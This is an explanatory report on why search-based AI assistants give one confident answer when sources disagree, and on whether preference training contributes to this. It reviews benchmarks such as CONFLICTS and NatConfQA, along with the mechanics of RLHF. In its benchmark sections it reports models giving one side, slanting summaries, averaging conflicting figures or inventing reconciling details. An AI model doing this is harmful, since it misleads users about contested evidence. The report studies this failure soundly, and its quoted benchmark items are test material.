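# Why AI assistants give one confident answer when sources disagree, and how preference training contributes

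## What does it mean for an assistant to turn conflicting evidence into one answer?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer many questions by searching the web and writing a reply from the pages they find. When those pages contradict each other, an assistant can report both claims, choose one, or combine them into a vague statement. A reader who sees only the reply often cannot tell which of these happened. Preference training, in which a company adjusts a model towards answers that people chose over alternatives, is one suspected cause of one-sided replies.

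*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents CONFLICTS, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with rules for scoring the answers) built from 458 questions and the web pages that Google returned for them. Its questions include "Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes?" One passage for this question says that a few small human studies found that intermittent fasting led to weight loss and lower insulin requirements in patients with either type of diabetes. Another lists people with diabetes among those who should avoid the diet. A third describes fasting as an effective drug-free treatment option for type 2 diabetes. Annotators had to judge whether one person could reasonably agree with all the passages at once. They decided that nobody could, and classified the question as one with conflicting opinions or research outcomes.

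An assistant might reply, "Yes. Fasting helps people with diabetes lose weight and reduces the insulin they need." The search results support this, but the reader can't tell from the reply that one of them contained a warning for people with diabetes.

Or it might reply, "Fasting could possibly help some people with diabetes, but it is hard to say for sure." This is less misleading but not much more useful, because it doesn't tell the reader what the assistant is unsure about or where to look to learn more.

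A better reply might be: "The sources disagree. Two describe benefits, and one of these cites a few small human studies in which patients lost weight and needed less insulin. Another advises people with diabetes not to follow this diet. The benefits are better supported here, since the warning cites no studies, but the studies were small and don't settle whether fasting is safe for you." This reply is based on three short passages, not the medical literature, so it is an example of a form of answer and not treatment advice. It also goes further than the benchmark requires by judging which view is better supported. For questions of this type, Cattan and colleagues define the expected behaviour as a neutral summary of the different viewpoints.

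### A hedge and a disagreement report

The vague reply is a hedge, meaning wording that expresses the speaker's own doubt, such as "I think" or "possibly". The longer reply is a disagreement report, which states that sources differ and explains what each side claims. A disagreement report may also judge which side has better support.

"Possibly" expresses the speaker's uncertainty, while "the sources disagree" is a claim about documents that anyone can check by opening them. The two are easy to confuse because both make an answer sound less final. An assistant with the three fasting passages in its input can report with full confidence that they conflict.

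An assistant can even be certain of the answer and still report a disagreement. Another question in CONFLICTS asks when season 5 of *Prison Break* came out. One page lists April 4, 2017 for the premiere and May 30 for the final episode, while another wrongly lists May 30 as the release date. The assistant could report this disagreement without expressing any doubt: "It premiered on April 4, 2017; one site has May 30, but that was the last episode." Whether users need to hear about the mistaken site is a separate question, and under the benchmark, the assistant should ignore it. The reverse case is just as common. An assistant that half-remembers an obscure date should hedge, even if no sources disagree about it.

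Expressions of doubt and reports of disagreement also need different tests. Researchers usually assess expressions of doubt by their calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is correct. An assistant that claims 70% confidence and is right in 70% of such cases is perfectly calibrated, but that figure doesn't show who disagrees with whom, or on what evidence. Assessing a report of disagreement requires comparing it with the documents.

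Disagreement among sources is often a good reason for doubt, but an assistant's hedges do not always reflect it. Cattan and colleagues read 40 unsatisfactory answers from the best-performing model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its "thinking" mode. When the sources contained conflicting opinions, the model gave a single viewpoint or slanted the summary strongly towards one. When the sources agreed, or some were merely out of date, it frequently hedged. Since all 40 answers were chosen because they had failed, they cannot show how common either error is.

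The distinction matters for preference training because most measurements of how people and scoring models treat uncertain-sounding answers concern hedges. If raters mark down "I think", we can't infer from that alone how they would treat "two studies found a benefit and a third did not".

### Where a conflict can lie

The assistants' search modes use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search tool finds pages that match the question, software cuts them into passages and keeps the most relevant ones, and the model writes its reply from a single input containing the question and those passages. In CONFLICTS, each question came with an average of about nine search results. For each result, the model received the web address, the title, Google's short snippet, the publication date if there was one, and an excerpt of 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The standard instruction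 was to give "a high-quality and concise answer" from those results alone, with citations. It included no guidance on what to do if the results disagreed.

Splitting pages into snippets can make sources appear to conflict. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", Google's snippets offered 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other dates. Cattan and colleagues read the full articles and found that the dates belonged to different events, such as the founding of a division or the release of a car.

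Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when two pieces of information available to a model give incompatible answers to the same question. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorts these conflicts by where the two pieces of information are, and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) still uses that division.

The conflict may be between documents, as in the fasting example. Xu and colleagues name misinformation and outdated pages as the main causes of such conflicts. The fasting example shows another cause, honest disagreement about research.

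The conflict may instead be between a document and the model's memory, which is what the model absorbed in training and stores in its numerical weights. Suppose a model had learned from older texts that people with diabetes should never fast, and the search then returned only favourable studies. The documents would agree with each other but contradict the model. Such conflicts are hard to avoid because the weights stay fixed after training while the world keeps changing.

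The conflict may also lie within the model's own memory. A model might answer yes to "Is fasting good for diabetics?" and also yes to "Should diabetics avoid fasting?", with no documents involved. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) traces this mainly to contradictory training data and counts only two notable earlier studies of it. Xu and colleagues also point to randomness in how a model picks its words and to later attempts to edit particular facts in its weights.

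These conflicts interact. In experiments that Xu and colleagues review, models tended to favour whichever document matched what they had learned in training, so when two web pages conflict, an assistant may favour the one that resembles its training data. They also describe a 2022 study by Chen and colleagues in which contradictions between passages had very little effect on a question-answering model's confidence. Those systems were much older than today's assistants, but if the result carried over, readers could not count on an assistant to hedge whenever its sources conflict.

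Conflicts between sources matter most for a reader who relies on a searching assistant, but they have received less attention than conflicts between documents and a model's memory. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) addresses this gap with 5,781 test cases of conflict within the supplied text. All seven models in the study had trouble resolving these conflicts and tended to favor evidence that came earlier in the input. The study also found traces of the conflict in the models' internal activity, so a model may have detected a disagreement that its answer omits.

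When Cattan and colleagues added the correct type of conflict to the instruction, the share of answers showing the expected behaviour rose by 24 percentage points on average, which suggests that the problem isn't simply an inability to write the right kind of answer. Part of that gain must come from the model no longer having to identify the type itself, a task on which the best model scored only 65.3%. But a model that can summarise both sides when prompted, and often doesn't otherwise, may also have a habit of giving one answer. Developers shape such habits through preference training.

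### How preference training works

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. At this stage, it continues text but does not yet answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then continued with text about state governors, gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later training stages, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

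Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form of preference training. Before it starts, developers train the model on examples of questions with good answers so that it learns to reply. Raters then compare two answers to the same question and choose one. For the fasting question, a rater might see the flat "yes" next to an answer that reports the disagreement. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and use them to train a reward model. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used choices on about 33,000 questions. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small addition that produces a single number, the reward, for each answer.

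The link between rewards and choices is a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of answers A and B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Let the flat answer have a reward of 1.2 and the disagreement report a reward of 0.8. The difference is 0.4, and $\sigma(0.4)$ is about 0.60, so the model predicts that raters will choose the flat answer in 60% of comparisons. Adding ten points to both rewards would change nothing, because only the difference counts.

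Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' choices. For each pair, the error is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. With the rewards above, the error is about 0.51 if the rater picked the flat answer and 0.91 if the rater picked the report, so the less expected choice changes the scores more. The data record which answer the rater chose but not why. A rater may have preferred the flat answer because it was shorter, or because the report was badly written, but the error is the same whatever the reason.

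In the last step the assistant writes answers to a fresh set of questions, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the assistant's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. As Lambert sets it out, the aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the assistant in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the same assistant before this step began. The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty that grows as the assistant's answers move away from its starting point. The developers set the penalty's strength, $\beta$, and the smaller it is, the further the assistant can move to gain reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used alternative, has no separate reward model. It trains the assistant directly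 on the pairs, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

### The causal claim

The report examines the claim that this procedure teaches assistants to leave out disagreements between sources. The claim depends on three links, and each needs its own evidence.

For preference training to contribute to this behavior, raters must choose an answer that gives only one position over an equally well-written answer that reports the disagreement more often than not, even though the sources conflict. A dislike of hedging would not be enough unless raters react the same way to reports of disagreement.

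The reward model must then learn that dislike. It could learn it accurately, or it could overshoot. Reports and hedges share a lot of vocabulary ("some", "however", "not settled"), so a reward model that has learned to mark down vagueness might mark down both. It could also learn almost nothing about reports if they rarely appear in the pairs it trains on.

Finally, training must amplify raters' dislike of answers that report disagreement. An assistant that merely reproduced a 60–40 split among raters would still report the disagreement about fasting in two answers out of five. Preference training can explain an assistant that almost never reports it only if optimizing for reward pushes the assistant well past the raters' split, despite the penalty for moving away from its starting point.

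## When should an assistant report a disagreement, and when should it settle it?

Preference training does harm here only if it teaches assistants to leave out disagreements that readers need to know about. Many single answers are right even though the search results contain other answers. A single answer fails when it omits a position that the available evidence doesn't rule out and that could change what the reader believes or does. The flat "yes" to the fasting question fails by that standard, but giving only one premiere date for *Prison Break* doesn't.

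### Five types of conflict

Cattan and colleagues sort the questions in CONFLICTS into five types, each with its own expected behaviour.

| Type | Questions | Example | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without alternatives or expressions of doubt |
| Complementary information | 115 | Who has the biggest airport? | Combine the partial answers without presenting them as a debate |
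| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Where did the hot dog originate? | Report the debate and summarise the views neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | How many people have been on the International Space Station? | Give the most recent answer; mentioning older ones is optional |
| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Answer from reliable sources and ignore the false one |

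An assistant needs to report a disagreement only when the sources contain conflicting opinions or research outcomes, as they do for a quarter of the questions in the set. When the conflict comes from outdated information, the assistant may mention the older sources. For the remaining 281 questions, or 61%, it would be a mistake to tell the reader that the sources disagree. These shares reflect how the researchers chose their questions, so they don't show how often an ordinary search calls for each kind of answer.

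An assistant asked when the Titanic sailed could invent a dispute. One page gives the date as April 10, 1912, and another gives April 1912, which is the same answer with less detail. A third page mentions April 11, but that is when the ship anchored at Queenstown in Ireland, so it would be false to say that sources differ on the sailing date.

A single answer to the question of which airport is largest can mislead even when nobody disagrees. King Fahd International Airport in Saudi Arabia is the largest by land area, while Atlanta's airport handles the most passengers. An assistant should explain that the answer depends on the measure, because a reader who is told only about King Fahd may have meant passengers.

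For the space station question, Cattan and colleagues rejected an answer that gave 258 visitors as of May 2022 and then added that other sources put the figure above 260, as if the two claims conflicted. They accepted an answer that gave 279 visitors as of March 2024 and listed the older totals with their dates, so the reader could see why the figures differed.

The rejected answer about the hot dog's origin covered only the Chicago-style version, which dates from the Great Depression. The accepted answer reported that historians debate the origin and that Frankfurt and Vienna both claim to have invented the sausage. Assistants handle this type far worse than the others.

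Misinformation is the hardest type to apply, because someone has to know which source is wrong. The prompt that Cattan and colleagues wrote for classifying conflicts illustrates the type with the question "What is the capital of Israel?", treating Jerusalem as correct and Tel Aviv as incorrect. Israel designates Jerusalem as its capital, but most countries don't recognise it as such and keep their embassies in the Tel Aviv area. An assistant would answer in one word if it classified the question as misinformation, but would explain the dispute over the city's status if it classified the question as conflicting opinions.

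The expected behaviours are the researchers' approximation of how a person would respond, supported by earlier papers rather than tests on readers. They are sensible conventions, but an answer that breaks one doesn't necessarily harm anyone. They also leave unclear whether a "neutral" summary of two views should give them equal space or tell the reader that one has much better support.

### How much doubt is enough to mention the other side?

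*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) offers a way to fill that gap by applying probability theory to conflicts between a retrieved document and the model's memory. It starts from an incident in May 2024, when Google's AI search answers advised users to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. The advice came from a forum joke and a satirical article.

When a document and the model's memory give different answers, Bayes' rule relates the odds after looking at the evidence to the odds before:

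$$\frac{P(\text{document right} \mid E)}{P(\text{memory right} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{document right})}{P(\text{memory right})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{document right})}{P(E \mid \text{memory right})}$$

Here $E$ is the evidence. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, or how often documents are right in such conflicts compared with the model's memory. The second is how strongly the evidence favours the document over the memory.

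Suppose the prior odds are 9 to 1 for the document. The assistant then finds evidence that is six times as likely if the document is wrong and the memory right. Perhaps the page is old, and the model gives the same different answer every time it is asked without the page. The new odds are

$$\frac{9}{1} \times \frac{1}{6} = 1.5$$

or 3 to 2. If one of the two answers must be right, the document's has a 60% chance. An assistant that has to choose should choose it, but the other answer still has a 40% chance. A reader who sees only the document's answer would be misled in four such cases out of ten, with no sign that anything was in doubt. Had the same evidence favoured the document, the odds would be 54 to 1, or 98%, and leaving out the other answer would usually cost the reader little.

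The result is also sensitive to the prior. At prior odds of 4 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, the same evidence leaves only a 40% chance that the document is right, and the assistant should choose the other answer. Few people could say whether a health website deserves 80% or 90% trust. Stating both answers gives the reader some protection if the assistant's estimate of that trust is wrong.

Pham and Tran argue that most existing methods ignore the prior, because their designers decide in advance how to treat a conflict. Some methods follow the document, and others rely mainly on the model's memory. Pham and Tran score a correct answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and a refusal to answer as 0. If $\pi$ is the share of documents that are right, a fixed method's average score is

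$$S(\pi) = \pi \, S_{\text{right}} + (1 - \pi) \, S_{\text{wrong}}$$

where the two terms are its scores with right and wrong documents. This is a straight line, and different methods have different lines. With the model Qwen3.5-35B, a plain prompt scored 70.5 per 100 questions when the supplied facts were right and −63.9 when they were wrong. Astute RAG, which relies more on the model's memory, scored 40.1 and −8.4. The two lines cross at about 65%. If more than 65% of the documents are right, the plain prompt does better, and below that Astute RAG does. Someone who knew the share could switch between them and do at least as well as either.

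These scores come from GRACE, a benchmark that Pham and Tran built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They tested the models on each question with four versions of the supporting facts: all correct, the key fact missing, the key fact replaced by a wrong one, and the right and wrong facts side by side. Since the question stayed the same, any difference in score came from the supplied facts. None of the thirteen existing methods did well with both right and wrong facts.

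One of those methods, AdaCAD, shows why detecting a conflict isn't enough to resolve it. AdaCAD pushes an answer towards the document, and pushes harder the more the document changes the model's prediction. When Llama 3.1 8B received a wrong fact, the push averaged 0.375 on questions it could answer correctly unaided and 0.367 on those it couldn't. That difference is well within the margin of error, so the size of the disagreement didn't indicate whether the model's own answer was right. On the questions Llama could answer unaided, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 70% of the time, compared with 20% for a plain prompt.

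Pham and Tran's system first prompts the model several times to recall facts relevant to the question. A small trained component then estimates how likely each fact is to be true, partly from how consistently the model repeats it. The model writes an answer in the form "According to the provided information, X. As far as I know, Y." If the task requires one final answer, a classifier estimates each candidate's probability, adjusted for the share of documents the user expects to be right. The system commits to the best candidate if its probability exceeds 50%. Under the scoring above, committing to an answer with probability $q$ scores $2q - 1$ on average, which is better than refusing only when $q$ is above one half. In the worked example, committing scores 0.2 on average.

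The system can commit to an answer and still show the reader the alternative. Its answers report what the source contains and hedge the model's own claim. The hedges gave some indication of accuracy. Qwen's recalled answers were right 80% of the time when it wrote that it was confident, 42% when it wrote "I believe" or similar, and 28% when it wrote that it was unsure. But two thirds of its answers contained no such wording.

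On GRACE overall, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen, against 29.4 for the best existing method. When the supplied fact was wrong, the plain prompt produced a wrong answer with no warning in 69% of cases. The new system did so in 11%, mostly because it gave fewer wrong answers. It was still wrong in about 22% of these cases, and about half of those wrong answers included a warning about a conflict. Pham and Tran did not test whether people notice such warnings or act on them.

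The advantage was less dependable elsewhere. On ClashEval, a benchmark in which researchers had altered 89% of the documents, the system with Llama scored −29.1, which beat the plain prompt by 11 points but still meant more wrong answers than right ones. On questions about housing law, where Qwen's memory was usually wrong, the system scored 2.0 and the plain prompt 11.4. When GRACE supplied the right and wrong facts together, which comes closest to a conflict between sources, the system with Qwen scored 55.0, while a simpler method that samples several answers and picks the most consistent one scored 57.2. The reasoning from Bayes' rule applies equally to conflicts between web pages, but this system has not shown an advantage there.

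### The case against reporting everything

Even if a 40% chance of error is too much to hide, reporting every disagreement can mislead people. The main problem is what journalists call false balance, which means giving two positions equal space when the evidence for one is far stronger. If a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism, an answer with one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no" could describe both camps accurately and still leave the parent badly misinformed about the science.

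Counting pages doesn't solve this, because websites copy each other. Suppose five pages make the same claim, and each one alone would double the odds that the claim is true. Together they multiply the odds by $2^5 = 32$ if their writers worked independently, but only by 2 if four of them copied the fifth. "Five sources support this and one disputes it" would be accurate in both cases but misleading in the second. Copying can also make an eccentric view seem to have several independent supporters.

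Some sources don't deserve a mention. For example, an assistant doesn't need to report that sources disagree about putting glue in pizza sauce. If it had to report a dispute whenever a single page dissented, anyone could create a dispute by publishing a page.

Reporting a disagreement also takes up the reader's time. Someone who asks for a release date doesn't want to read about a website that got it wrong, and warnings that appear too often lose their value. With Qwen, Pham and Tran's system flagged a conflict in 77% of cases with a wrong fact and in 13% of cases with only right ones. If those rates held in a setting where nine documents in ten are right, 1,000 questions would produce about 77 warnings about wrong documents and 114 about right ones. Around 60% of the warnings would be false alarms, and readers might learn to skip them.

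These reasons justify leaving some things out and giving positions unequal space, but they don't justify hiding a serious disagreement, because an assistant can say how strong the evidence is for each position. It could tell the parent, "No. Large studies have found no link. The claim spread from a 1998 paper that the journal later retracted." This is barely longer than a flat "no", and it helps a reader who has already seen the claim elsewhere. The assistant can likewise say when five articles repeat one press release.

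Tech and Social Cohesion's *The AI changed my mind. Should it?* quotes the researcher Jonathan Stray, who argues that better facts and arguments ought to persuade people, and that "a news bot that could never change your views would be dysfunctional". An assistant that weighs the evidence openly will sometimes favour one side, but it can still report the other.

The reply works less well for disputes about values. No study could settle whether humans are fundamentally good or evil, one of the questions in CONFLICTS. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* rejects "objectivity", in the sense of balance, as too incoherent to be useful. Instead, it proposes answering controversial questions so that as many people as possible on each side would say the answer fairly includes their perspective. That test is reasonable for disputes about values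 but poor for the vaccine question, since people who hold a badly supported view may reject any accurate account of the evidence as unfair.

For factual questions, an assistant should mention the other position when the chance that it is right, multiplied by the harm that knowing about it could prevent, outweighs the effort of reading another sentence. It can leave out the wrong date for *Prison Break* because both the chance and the harm are small. It should include the warning about fasting, even if the warning is probably too broad, because a person who takes insulin and stops eating can develop dangerously low blood sugar.

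### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their assistants

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version), the company's published description of how its models should behave, calls the assistant a tool for empowering users and aims to maximise their autonomy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, and tone and style as weaker defaults that a model may adjust based on context. On that reading, a user who asks for a short answer has changed the style but has not asked to hear only one side of a disagreement.

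OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* calls for objectivity by default, especially where political, cultural or ideological viewpoints compete. It says the goal "isn't to offer a single answer" but to help users explore several perspectives.

Anthropic has published statements about political questions in the voice of its model, Claude. They describe Claude as trying to discuss politics as objectively and fairly as possible, explain different perspectives, and avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues where reasonable people can disagree.

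These passages are clearest about disputes over politics and values. Three web pages that conflict about diabetes raise a different problem, because evidence can favour one of them. The assistant could fall into false balance if it treats the pages as "perspectives" to explore, or drop the warning if it treats the question as purely factual. The general commitment to truthfulness and objectivity applies here, but the assistant must still work out how much space to give each page.

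A written policy also doesn't guarantee the behaviour. OpenAI calls the Model Spec a target, usually set up to three months ahead of what its models do, and acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with it. Guo and Wolfe (2026) introduced tests that measure how closely OpenAI's models follow the document. The tests are meant to cover as many of its rules as possible with a few examples each, so a model could score well overall and still handle conflicting sources badly. If preference training does teach an OpenAI model to present one side of a contested question, that is a serious bug under the company's policy.

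## How often do assistants report only one side of conflicting sources?

To test how assistants handle conflicting sources, researchers usually give a model several documents that contradict each other, ask a question, and check whether the answer mentions the contradiction. Some graders also accept an answer that only hedges. The share of answers that fail ranges from under a fifth to nearly all, depending on the documents, the instructions and the grading.

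Assistants probably face such conflicts often. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, ran Google searches on questions that have one clear answer and found that as many as 25% led to conflicting information. Their annotators listed the answers they found in the search snippets and picked the correct one. Snippets can make pages seem to conflict when they don't, as with the dates for Toyota, so the true share may be lower. Including questions of opinion, which their QACC dataset leaves out, would raise it. The researchers measured how well three language models answered the QACC questions, but not how often a model hides the conflict.

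### Short passages and planted facts

*WikiContradict* (2024), an early benchmark of how models handle conflicting sources, has 253 questions, each with two short Wikipedia passages that answer it differently. A good answer conveys both. People made more than 3,500 judgements of answers from five models, all of which struggled to reflect the conflict, especially when noticing it took some reasoning. With one prompt, the graders judged 12.5% of GPT-4's answers correct and 81.3% only partly correct. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 54.2% and 45.8%. Both models are now old, but the gap between them shows that difficult passages weren't the only cause of incomplete answers.

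Search results are much longer than two short passages. In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, Kurfali and Östling (2025) hid three mutually exclusive statements in long documents. The models almost always picked one and gave it with no sign of doubt. They favoured statements that appeared more than once or came later in the text. The 2026 study of 5,781 conflicts found the opposite effect of position, so position seems to matter, but not always in the same direction. The preference for repeated statements is a bigger concern on the web, where sites copy each other.

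*Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports a similar test in several languages, with much the same result. When the text was about 1,000 words long, the models responded to nearly every query with a single answer and didn't mention the alternative. At 25,000 words, some models more often missed both answers. The prompt included the instruction "Answer with only the full name", which leaves no room to report a disagreement. When the researchers removed this instruction in some settings, the models reported more of the contradictions but still missed a large majority.

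These tests show that models can fail to mention a direct contradiction. But planted statements are artificial, and a model that stops at the first name it finds may never have compared the two statements. The results are weaker evidence of how models handle web pages that discuss the same question at length and disagree.

### Conflicts between real sources

Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus or Conflict?*, built a benchmark called NatConfQA from two fact-checking datasets about climate and health, in which some claims have evidence on both sides. Annotators wrote 677 questions based on the claims, 269 of them with conflicting answers, and marked which answers conflicted. Each question comes with an average of between five and six passages of about 250 words each.

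The main measure of whether a model reports conflicts is

$$\text{conflict recall} = \frac{\text{conflicting pairs that the answer presents as conflicting}}{\text{all conflicting pairs marked by annotators}}$$

One question is how much warming greenhouse gases have caused, and the passages give 0.45°C and 0.8°C. An answer scores 100% if it gives both figures and makes clear that they conflict, and zero if it gives only one.

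With a standard prompt, average conflict recall ranged from 37.8% for GPT-4o to 67.8% for OpenAI's o3, with six other models in between. Instructing the models to identify conflicts raised the scores by 7.5 to 27.6 points, to 65.4% for GPT-4o and 84.4% for o3. The models had evidently been able to report many of the conflicts they left out. But on questions without any conflict, the instruction lowered the quality of answers by up to 5.5 points. It also helped much less when only some of the answers to a question conflicted, raising average recall from 46.0% to 53.3%.

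Models sometimes miss a conflict without picking a side. An annotator read 160 answers from four models and found errors in half of them. In 42% of the faulty answers, the model gave only one side. In 17%, it merged the conflicting claims into something more general, for instance by averaging the numbers. Averaging the two warming figures would give 0.625°C, which neither source supports. In another 13%, the model made up information that reconciled the sources. So about 21% of all 160 answers gave only one side, and about 36%, including those, hid the conflict or explained it away.

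These rates apply to questions that annotators wrote to bring out a conflict. In an ordinary search, the conflict may be harder to spot or matter less to the question. The scores come from an AI judge, o4-mini, whose grades correlated with a person's at just above 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

*Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2026) presents ConfRAG, a benchmark of 1,814 questions with full web pages of about 2,000 words each. The pages contradict each other for 57.2% of the questions, a high share partly because Yuan and colleagues selected controversial questions. One question is whether people with a cold should avoid dairy. One page says yes because a milk protein can increase mucus, while two others say no and add that milk can soothe a sore throat.

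Yuan and colleagues gave each model five pages per question and told it how many positions the pages contained. The model had to sort the pages by position and state each position with its reasons. GPT-4.1 recovered 45% of the positions on average and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 36%. GPT-4.1 did worse with more positions, recovering 48% when there were two and 32% when there were four.

Human volunteers scored only 51% on a sample of 150 questions, partly because the scoring looked for particular keywords and could miss a correct answer that was worded differently. GPT-4.1's score therefore doesn't show that it overlooks more than half of the positions it reads. The models were further behind the volunteers at sorting the pages, where GPT-4.1 scored 0.47 out of 1 and the volunteers 0.69. Since the instructions stated the number of positions, ConfRAG measures whether a model can separate them when asked,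 not what it would do for a user who just asks about milk.

### Default behaviour on CONFLICTS

CONFLICTS is closer to that situation because its standard prompt asks only for a good, concise answer. Cattan and colleagues took its 458 questions from collections likely to produce conflicts. Some cover fast-changing facts, some have answers that depend on time or place, some are unambiguous questions from QACC, and some are controversial yes-or-no questions.

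Two annotators with linguistic expertise independently labelled each question with one of the five conflict types. They then discussed any disagreements, and a third expert reviewed the result. To speed up the reading, the annotators also saw an answer that Gemini 1.5 Pro had written from each page. They were told to treat these answers as optional hints, but the answers may still have drawn their attention to the conflicts that a Gemini model detects.

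An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the answers on what share of their factual sentences the search results supported, whether they contained the correct fact when there was one, and whether they showed the expected behaviour for the type of conflict. To grade behaviour, the judge received the question, a description of the conflict type and its expected behaviour, a few good and bad examples, and the answer, but not the search results. It could therefore recognise an answer that read like a neutral summary of a debate but couldn't check whether the answer had left out a position. Its verdicts matched human judgements on 89 of 100 examples.

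The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking, showed the expected behaviour in 68.3% of its answers with the standard prompt. The other models scored between 59.4% and 67.2%. Cattan and colleagues broke down the best model's results by conflict type and tested three other prompts.

| Prompt | Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Outdated information or misinformation | Complementary information | No conflict |
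|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 36.2% | 74.2% | 83.3% | 78.4% |
| Classify the conflict, then answer | 73.3% | 75.8% | 83.3% | 74.7% |
| Classify and answer in one step | 69.8% | 78.8% | 78.1% | 71.0% |
| Told the correct type | 87.9% | 80.3% | 94.7% | 90.1% |

With the standard prompt, the model succeeded on 36.2% of the questions with conflicting opinions or research outcomes and failed on nearly two thirds. The failures include answers that mention both sides but lean heavily towards one, so the share of answers that give only one side must be lower. Because there are just 115 questions of this type, the success rate has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

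Common accuracy checks would not have caught the problem. Across all types, the search results supported 96.2% of the factual sentences in the model's answers. The flat "yes" to the fasting question would pass the same check because two of the three passages support it.

### A missing habit or a failure to notice?

A model may leave out a disagreement because it didn't notice it, or because it noticed and gave one answer anyway. The table supports the second explanation more. When the model had to classify the type of conflict from the same pages before answering, its score on conflicting opinions doubled from 36.2% to 73.3%. Being told the correct type added another 14.6 points. So about 70% of the total improvement came from making the model think about the conflict before it answered.

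The best classification accuracy that Cattan and colleagues measured was 65.3%. That figure doesn't show how often models miss conflicts, because it covers all five types and a model can choose the wrong type while still recognising the disagreement. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeated the classification test in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* and reported results for each type. They used the F1 score, which combines how many cases of a type the model finds with how often it is right when it names that type. With thinking turned off, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on conflicting opinions (76 out of 100), the type that the thinking version had handled worst in its answers. It scored 61 on questions with no conflict.

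Still, a model that finds a conflict when prompted may not look for one otherwise. One-sided answers could therefore come as much from failing to compare the sources as from failing to report what they say. Telling a model the type of conflict can also reveal what kind of answer the researchers want. Khatri and colleagues, for example, included a description of the expected behaviour when they gave a model the type.

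With the standard prompt, the model failed on 21.6% of the questions where the sources agreed, often because it hedged needlessly, so a general preference for sounding certain doesn't explain the results either.

The size of the problem is much less certain than the table suggests. Khatri and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash write new answers to 406 of the questions, using the original prompt with thinking switched off. Of the new answers, 87.9% showed the expected behaviour, compared with 65.7% in the original study with thinking off. On conflicting opinions, 82.4% of the new answers did, which would put the failure rate at 18% instead of 64%.

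The two figures for conflicting opinions aren't strictly comparable, because Cattan and colleagues broke down results by type only for the thinking mode. But they reported similar trends for their other models, so the thinking mode is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Google may also have changed the model since the first study. Grading is another likely cause, because both studies used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge but gave it different prompts and examples. An answer that mentions both sides but clearly favours one would fail under a strict judge and might pass under a lenient one.

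Human checks don't show which judge was better. Two people labelled 100 of the new answers, and the judge agreed with them on 92%. But about 90% of the answers passed, so a judge that approved everything would have done almost as well.

The new results also weaken the case that models notice disagreements but aren't in the habit of reporting them. Letting the model classify the conflict first raised its overall score by only 3.7 points. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the same answers, classifying first lowered the score by 1.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Telling the model the correct conflict type raised the score under both judges, by 7.4 and 5.7 points. The evidence that models recognise disagreements without reporting them therefore comes mostly from the original study and from the effect of instructions on NatConfQA.

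Newer models still miss some conflicts. Gemini 3.8 Flash classified 70.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same questions. Khatri and colleagues also took 96 questions on which the sources agreed and rewrote one search result for each to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 28% of these cases as having no conflict. An assistant can't report a conflict it hasn't detected, so better reporting habits alone would not fix those cases. Khatri and colleagues did not test the answers that Gemini 3.8 Flash writes.

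Other benchmarks define success differently, which makes rates even harder to compare. In one example from *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a memo schedules an event for October 28 and a website notice moves it to October 29. An answer that gives only the 28th scores zero, and one that reports both dates gets the point. Under CONFLICTS' rules, the memo is out of date, so an assistant could give the 29th without mentioning the memo.

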